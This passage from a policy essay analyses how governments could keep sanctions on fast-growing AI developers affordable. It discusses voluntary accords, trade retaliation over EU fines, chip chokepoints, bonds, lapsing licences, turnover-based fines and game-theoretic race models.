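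Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Reporting by NPR and Basu supports this. NPR describes four voluntary steps and mentions no penalty for skipping them, and Basu calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the accord but did not name any.

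The accord doesn't exempt anyone from existing law, and California sued OpenAI seven weeks later. The accord also leaves room to turn the four steps into regulations. But it let the companies show they were acting on safety without risking new penalties. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology.

Self-regulation can work if a public authority backs it. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite FINRA, a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers and enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator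 was a flawed idea.

### Retaliation by a home government

The clearest threats of retaliation have come from disputes over European penalties on American technology companies. These penalties concern competition, not AI safety, but the European Commission also enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models and could face similar threats over those.

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, 25 members of Congress urged him to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

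Two days after that report, the Commission fined Google another €890 million for using its search engine and app store to steer consumers towards its own services. The US Trade Representative responded that the decision created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced an investigation into the EU's trade practices. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that the EU would face a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

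Even a small tariff could cost Europe more than the fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of 1 percentage point on all of them would raise about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same. If European exporters bore a fifth of that by lowering their prices, they would lose about €1.1 billion in the first year. The fine goes to the EU, not to the exporters who lose sales, so carmakers and steelworkers may oppose a penalty that mostly benefits app developers and consumers. Threats against individual countries, such as the one over digital taxes, could also split the EU's members.

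The dispute remains unsettled. In October, the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that the United States had again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the law behind the July fine. Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026), published on December 1, describes a trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs reached 50 percent. The investigation into the technology fines appears unresolved.

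Some of the new tariffs are not responses to the fines. *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (Financial News, November 26, 2026) reported a proposal against 14 economies over their manufacturing practices, with comments due by January 5, 2027. In July the White House also announced double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries, which it accused of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. Retaliation deters an enforcer only if holding back would prevent the loss, so Europe would gain little by sparing Google if it faced high tariffs either way. The October warning tied lower tariffs to softer enforcement more clearly than the July threat did.

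So far the threats have not stopped the Commission from imposing fines, though they may have reduced or delayed them. The July fine was far below the legal maximum of a tenth of worldwide revenue, but that isn't proof that the threats reduced it, because regulators rarely impose the maximum even on companies with no government to defend them. A small country acting alone would have much more reason to give in than a bloc of 27 countries.

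### Companies that ask for limits

Some AI companies are asking governments to restrict them. The column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, December 2, 2026) describes appeals made two days earlier. Amodei proposed independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block the training or release of models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

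David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but all of it at a company earning $20 million.

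How strong this objection is depends on who has to comply. Laws like those in California and New York, which apply only to the largest developers, put little burden on start-ups. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and modify, so exempting every small company would leave some of the risk.

Leading companies could want such rules for both good and selfish reasons. A pause that applied to everyone would delay the leader but might let it keep its lead. A developer that feared its own models would also want the pause to be universal, since pausing alone would let others catch up. Anthropic has accepted some delay on its own. Amodei wrote that it had postponed training its next model for six weeks and pushed back some releases.

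A company's position on penalties is more revealing than its support for regulation in general. A developer takes a real risk when it supports a regulator that could block the developer's models. But if it also wants that regulator to replace state laws and private lawsuits, it may face fewer enforcers than it does now. Teachout suspects that companies prefer new regulatory bodies because they are easier to control than old ones.

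VandeHei and Allen note that companies had made similar appeals in September, and that eleven weeks had passed with "no new laws, no real enforcement". That description fits the federal government better than California, but the delay shows that support from several leading companies doesn't guarantee a law.

### Inability and unwillingness

An enforcer is unable to punish if it lacks the legal power, the evidence or the means to enforce a sanction. It is unwilling if it has all of these but chooses not to punish. The Justice Department was unwilling to seek a conviction of HSBC in 2012, and the guilty pleas two years later suggest that it could have done more. The US government was able and willing to restrict Anthropic in June 2026. Three months later its powers were much the same, but the president preferred self-policing. California is willing to sanction OpenAI, but the courts have not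 yet decided whether it can.

The earlier formula for the closing time doesn't account for this, because it treats *R*∗, the highest strength ratio at which the enforcer can bear the harm from sanctions, as constant. *R*∗ can fall within weeks if a president comes to see AI companies as allies, and it can rise again after an accident or an election. So the enforcement window could close before a defector outgrows anyone, and then reopen. The American companies that governments acted against, OpenAI and Anthropic, were two of the most valuable AI developers in 2026.

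A government that is unwilling to sanction a company can still become unable to if it waits several years. In that time, hospitals and ministries can build their work around the company's products, and the company can seek laws that remove other enforcers. Barnett distinguishes company influence, which governments can reverse, from dependence, which they can hardly reverse. This suggests that delay is more dangerous when it lets dependence grow than when it lets the company gain influence. Even after an election replaces officials who didn't want to act, hospitals would still need time to replace their computer systems.

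## Ways to keep sanctions affordable as defectors grow

Enforcers who wait can lose both the means and the will to punish. Some arrangements could slow this loss by lowering the strength ratio *R*, making the cost of a sanction depend less on *R*, collecting money before the defector grows, or raising penalties in line with its income. Nobody has tested most of these ideas on AI companies, so the case for them rests mainly on models and illustrative arithmetic.

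### Stronger enforcers

Governments that form a coalition only after a violation lose time arguing about what to do. A standing coalition could settle the penalties and each member's share of the burden in advance. With a growth gap of 1 and *R*∗ = 1, the highest *R* at which enforcers can start rises from 0.14 to 0.61 when the delay is cut from two years to six months.

Members still have to fund enforcement. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) models groups of nine whose members can contribute to a common good and to a punishment fund. The fund fines people who don't contribute to the common good, and spends a share of its money on fining cooperators who don't contribute to the fund. The fund dies out if this share is too small, because members leave others to finance it. It also dies out if the share is close to 100 percent, because it then hardly punishes people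 who don't contribute to the common good. A coalition on AI might therefore have to penalize governments that keep the safety rules but never help enforce them, perhaps by limiting their access to the coalition's chips.

Defectors can also run such a fund to punish cooperators. In Salahshour's model, these defectors take over when punishment is effective but cooperation brings little benefit, and the starting mix of strategies can also decide which side wins. Careless developers would be doing something similar if they jointly paid for campaigns against their critics.

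Enforcers could also use advanced AI. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff just before it gained its new powers, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If AI tools let each person do the work of five, and the unit's strength rose in proportion, the window would last 8 years longer with a growth gap of 0.2 and 1.6 years longer with a gap of 1. Tools that kept improving as fast as the defector's would help more, because they would shrink the growth gap.

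The best AI tools come from the companies the unit has to investigate. A company may keep its newest models to itself, and an evaluator can't assume a model will report its maker's violations. Using models from several competing companies would reduce this problem, but only if at least one of them sold the unit a model close to its best.

### Chokepoints

Chokepoints make the burden of imposing a sanction depend less on the defector's strength, but enforcers have to be ready to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development. Controls on specialized chips would be an important part of it. They favour an eventual halt, but argue governments should have the ability to stop even if they haven't yet agreed to use it. A government that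 became willing to act after an accident would then already have the means.

Barnett and Scher warn that training a leading model may not always take many thousands of advanced chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train and a defector can get only 5,000 that enforcers don't control. If better methods cut the number of chips needed to a sixth every year, the defector could train that model after about 20 months. If its chip supply also doubled every year, it would need a little over 14 months. By then the leading developers would probably have better models, so the controls might still keep the defector behind, but they would no longer stop it from training the dangerous model.

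Using a chokepoint can also weaken it, because a defector that loses its supply has a strong reason to find another source. Enforcers might get more from a credible threat to cut off chips than from a long embargo.

Access to customers can also be a chokepoint, as in the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The European Commission can now restrict access to the EU market for general-purpose AI models, including those of foreign companies, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Such a restriction works best against a company that depends on sales, since a developer that used its best model only for its own research would lose little from a sales ban.

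### Payment before the defector grows

A company could deposit a bond with an independent custodian, who would return the money if the company kept the rules. This deals with part of the commitment problem, since nobody has to rely on a promise to pay later. But a fixed bond deters less as the company grows. If revenue rises tenfold in a year, a bond that was worth 10 percent of annual revenue is worth only 1 percent, so the company would have to keep adding to it.

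If a licence lapses unless a regulator renews it, the company has to stop when nobody acts and has to make the case for continuing, so a slow or divided regulator does less harm. The licence should expire before *R* reaches *R*∗. If *R* is already half of *R*∗ and the growth gap is 1, *R* gets there in eight months, so an annual licence would be too long. Lapsing licences don't help much once hospitals depend on the product, because refusing to renew would hurt them as much as a suspension. The regulator may then renew the licence automatically.

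#### Commitments with agreed penalties

Developers could also accept penalties before anyone knows who will break the rules. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add this option to the race model in which developers go 1.5 times as fast without precautions. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to take precautions. Only a developer that breaks this promise risks punishment, by its rival or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to promise can skip precautions without punishment, but rivals that were willing to promise will then skip them too.

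A refuser therefore can't win easily against such a rival. If we ignore the small market income and the cost of making an agreement, two developers that keep their promises earn as much as two safe ones in the original race, while a refuser and its rival earn as much as two unsafe ones. So promising spreads more easily than refusing when the risk is above 33 percent, the lower limit of the dilemma. Below 33 percent, refusing spreads, and nobody punishes risks that are worth taking. Enforcers don't need to know the risk to get this result.

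The main weakness of these agreements is that developers can promise and then cheat. Han and colleagues find that cheaters can persist when punishment is inefficient. If punishing slows both sides by one step per round, the equations for this race imply that honest punishers spread more easily than cheaters only when the risk is above about 60 percent. If the cheater is strong enough to offset half of its slowdown, the threshold rises to about 72 percent. Such agreements would probably work best among developers that are still about equally strong.

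### Fines that grow with turnover

A fixed fine matters less to a company as it grows, so the EU's AI Act ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules on these models, withholding information, or refusing access to a model.

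The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply, according to the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The Act's higher limit of 7 percent or €35 million applies only to banned practices, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a law firm's copy of the text. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring and emotion recognition at work among these practices. A developer that skipped required safety tests on a general-purpose model would face the 3 percent limit.

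Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. But the rule uses the previous year's turnover, so if a company's revenue grows tenfold from one year to the next, the maximum fine is only 0.3 percent of current revenue, or about one day's worth. Basing the fine on the latest quarter would remove much of this advantage. The chance of escaping a fine also matters. A company that expects one maximum fine for every four violations faces an average penalty of 0.75 percent of turnover per violation, which it may accept in exchange for a few months' lead.

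Linking fines to turnover also doesn't make violations easier to find. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help its small staff. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, but an appeal carries some risk because the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

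### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Fear of causing a catastrophe may not be enough to make AI developers hold back without fines. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026), David Tan argues that this fear may have no effect once a race is under way.

Two developers compete to release a powerful AI worth *V*. Releasing it costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each developer loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, the first to release it can expect

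*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the other can expect

−(1 − *π*)*D*

A developer faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 80 percent, *V* is 30, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Going first is worth −6 and going second is worth −20, so each developer tries to go first, even though both would be better off if neither released the AI. If *D* doubles to 200, the values fall to −26 and −40, and going first is still better by 14. Tan calls the range of prizes for which developers release an AI at an expected loss the "suicide region". With *D* at 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and it widens as *D* rises.

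A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by a tenth of *D*, the loss if a catastrophe occurs. Its incentive to hurry therefore increases with *D*.

#### Whether restraint is possible

The result depends on the assumption that somebody will release the AI anyway. If one developer's waiting could persuade its rival to wait too, both could avoid the catastrophe, and *D* would matter again. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause.

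If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each does best to pause. If they fear it somewhat less, each may want to pause only if the other does too. They are most likely to race when they are almost level and don't fear catastrophe enough. A state that is behind may also race while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues seem more realistic about the period before a race becomes unstoppable, while Tan's model fits developers that no longer expect restraint from each other.

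#### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes making the developer that goes first liable for an additional loss that its rival doesn't share. In the example, releasing the AI benefits the two developers together only if *V* is at least 62.5. To deter release when *V* is lower, the liability has to be 200, or 2*D*. It has to cover both developers' losses because even a developer's own loss doesn't affect its decision.

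Nobody could collect this money after an existential disaster, because no courts or creditors would be left. Tan therefore suggests that developers post a bond in advance and forfeit it if they release an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not it causes harm. The bond can also be smaller than the penalty in Tan's equations, which the developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The probability of that is 20 percent here, so a bond of 40 units would be enough, because losing 40 for certain equals the average loss from a penalty of 200.

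For a global catastrophe, even a fifth of 2*D* would be far more than any company owns. Tan thinks smaller bonds could still discourage some releases, especially where the danger is severe but survivable. But a developer that expected to dominate everyone else might willingly forfeit its bond. The system also depends on evaluators who can recognize a dangerous model, since a developer whose model was mistakenly certified would get its money back.

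Sharing the prize has the same effect as liability in the model. If the second developer receives 40 percent of the prize in the example, neither wants to go first until *V* reaches 62.5. Tan mentions windfall clauses, in which developers agree in advance to share very large profits. However, the winner would have to share when others were least able to force it to. Developers could reduce this problem by exchanging stakes in each other's companies before the race, although a sufficiently powerful winner might ignore those too.

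### Weapons as equalizers

Technology can also change how much an actor's strength protects it. Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014), in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that early weapons such as spears made people more equal, because a weak member of a group could kill a strong one almost as easily as a strong member could kill a weak one.

One simulation used populations of 40 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 25 well-known strategies. Strategies that earned more left more copies in the next generation. In the version with weapons, a player got into a dispute after every 200 defections by itself or its opponents, and each dispute had a 5 percent chance of eliminating it. Over 100 generations, cooperative strategies lasted an average of 5.6 generations longer with weapons than without. Uncooperative strategies lasted an average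 of 8.8 fewer generations, about 6 instead of 15. Players who always cooperated gained the most, from 24 generations to 48, although they are the easiest to exploit.

The simulation shows how equal vulnerability affects cooperation, but it assumes that everyone is equally vulnerable and doesn't test whether weapons make them so. To support that claim, Phillips and colleagues rely on evidence about modern hunter-gatherers, including a study of 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa. Four of these killings seemed to have the community's approval and to target violent or disruptive people. This makes the idea plausible, but four cases are not much evidence.

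Players could also stop being equally vulnerable if strong players had better weapons or armour. A player with a 5 percent risk of dying in each dispute has about an even chance of surviving 13 or 14 disputes. If armour reduced the risk to 1 percent, the player would have the same chance of surviving 69.

AI probably widens the gap between leading developers and their regulators for now, though it may narrow the gap among those who can only use released models. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of its model, and the largest developers can use their newest models before anyone else has them. AI still helps small agencies, which can use a model they could never have trained to search a company's documents for violations.

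Even if AI made power more equal, the result might not be safer. Barnett and Scher expect openly released models to help malicious people. They doubt defences would keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, are easier to attack with than to defend against. Anyone who could seriously hurt a powerful defector could probably hurt everyone else too.

### Harmless innovation and entrenched enforcers

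Early sanctions rely on less evidence, and automatic ones leave less room for judgment, so both can punish developers that would have done no harm. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge's 1980 argument that people can't tell what a technology will do until it is in wide use, and by then it may be too hard to control. Early sanctions are therefore more likely to be mistaken, but the main reason to consider them is that waiting may make control too hard.

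The harm from sanctioning a careful developer by mistake depends on the sanction. Suppose a regulator knows that one of 20 small developers will turn out to be careless but can't tell which. If all 20 post refundable bonds of $10 million and lose 5 percent a year in interest, the 19 careful ones lose a total of $9.5 million a year. If the regulator fined each developer $10 million instead, the careful ones would lose $190 million. A bond is therefore much easier to justify than a fine when the evidence is weak. A $10 million bond could still ruin a start-up that has only $10 million, so it would be fairer to set the bond as a share of each developer's training budget.

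Voluntary commitments avoid more of these mistakes because a developer can refuse to join. But if the public would suffer most of the harm, two developers might both refuse precautions that everyone else needed, and a regulator would have good reason to require the precautions anyway.

The objection about entrenchment seems harder to answer. A coalition that can stop any dangerous developer by controlling advanced chips can also stop a harmless competitor of its own companies. Licences and certificates favour companies that can afford compliance departments, and officials may come to depend on those companies for expertise. Court review and refundable penalties help individual developers, but they don't reduce the coalition's power. Chip controls that expire unless several governments renew them would reduce it, though a patient defector might wait for them to expire.
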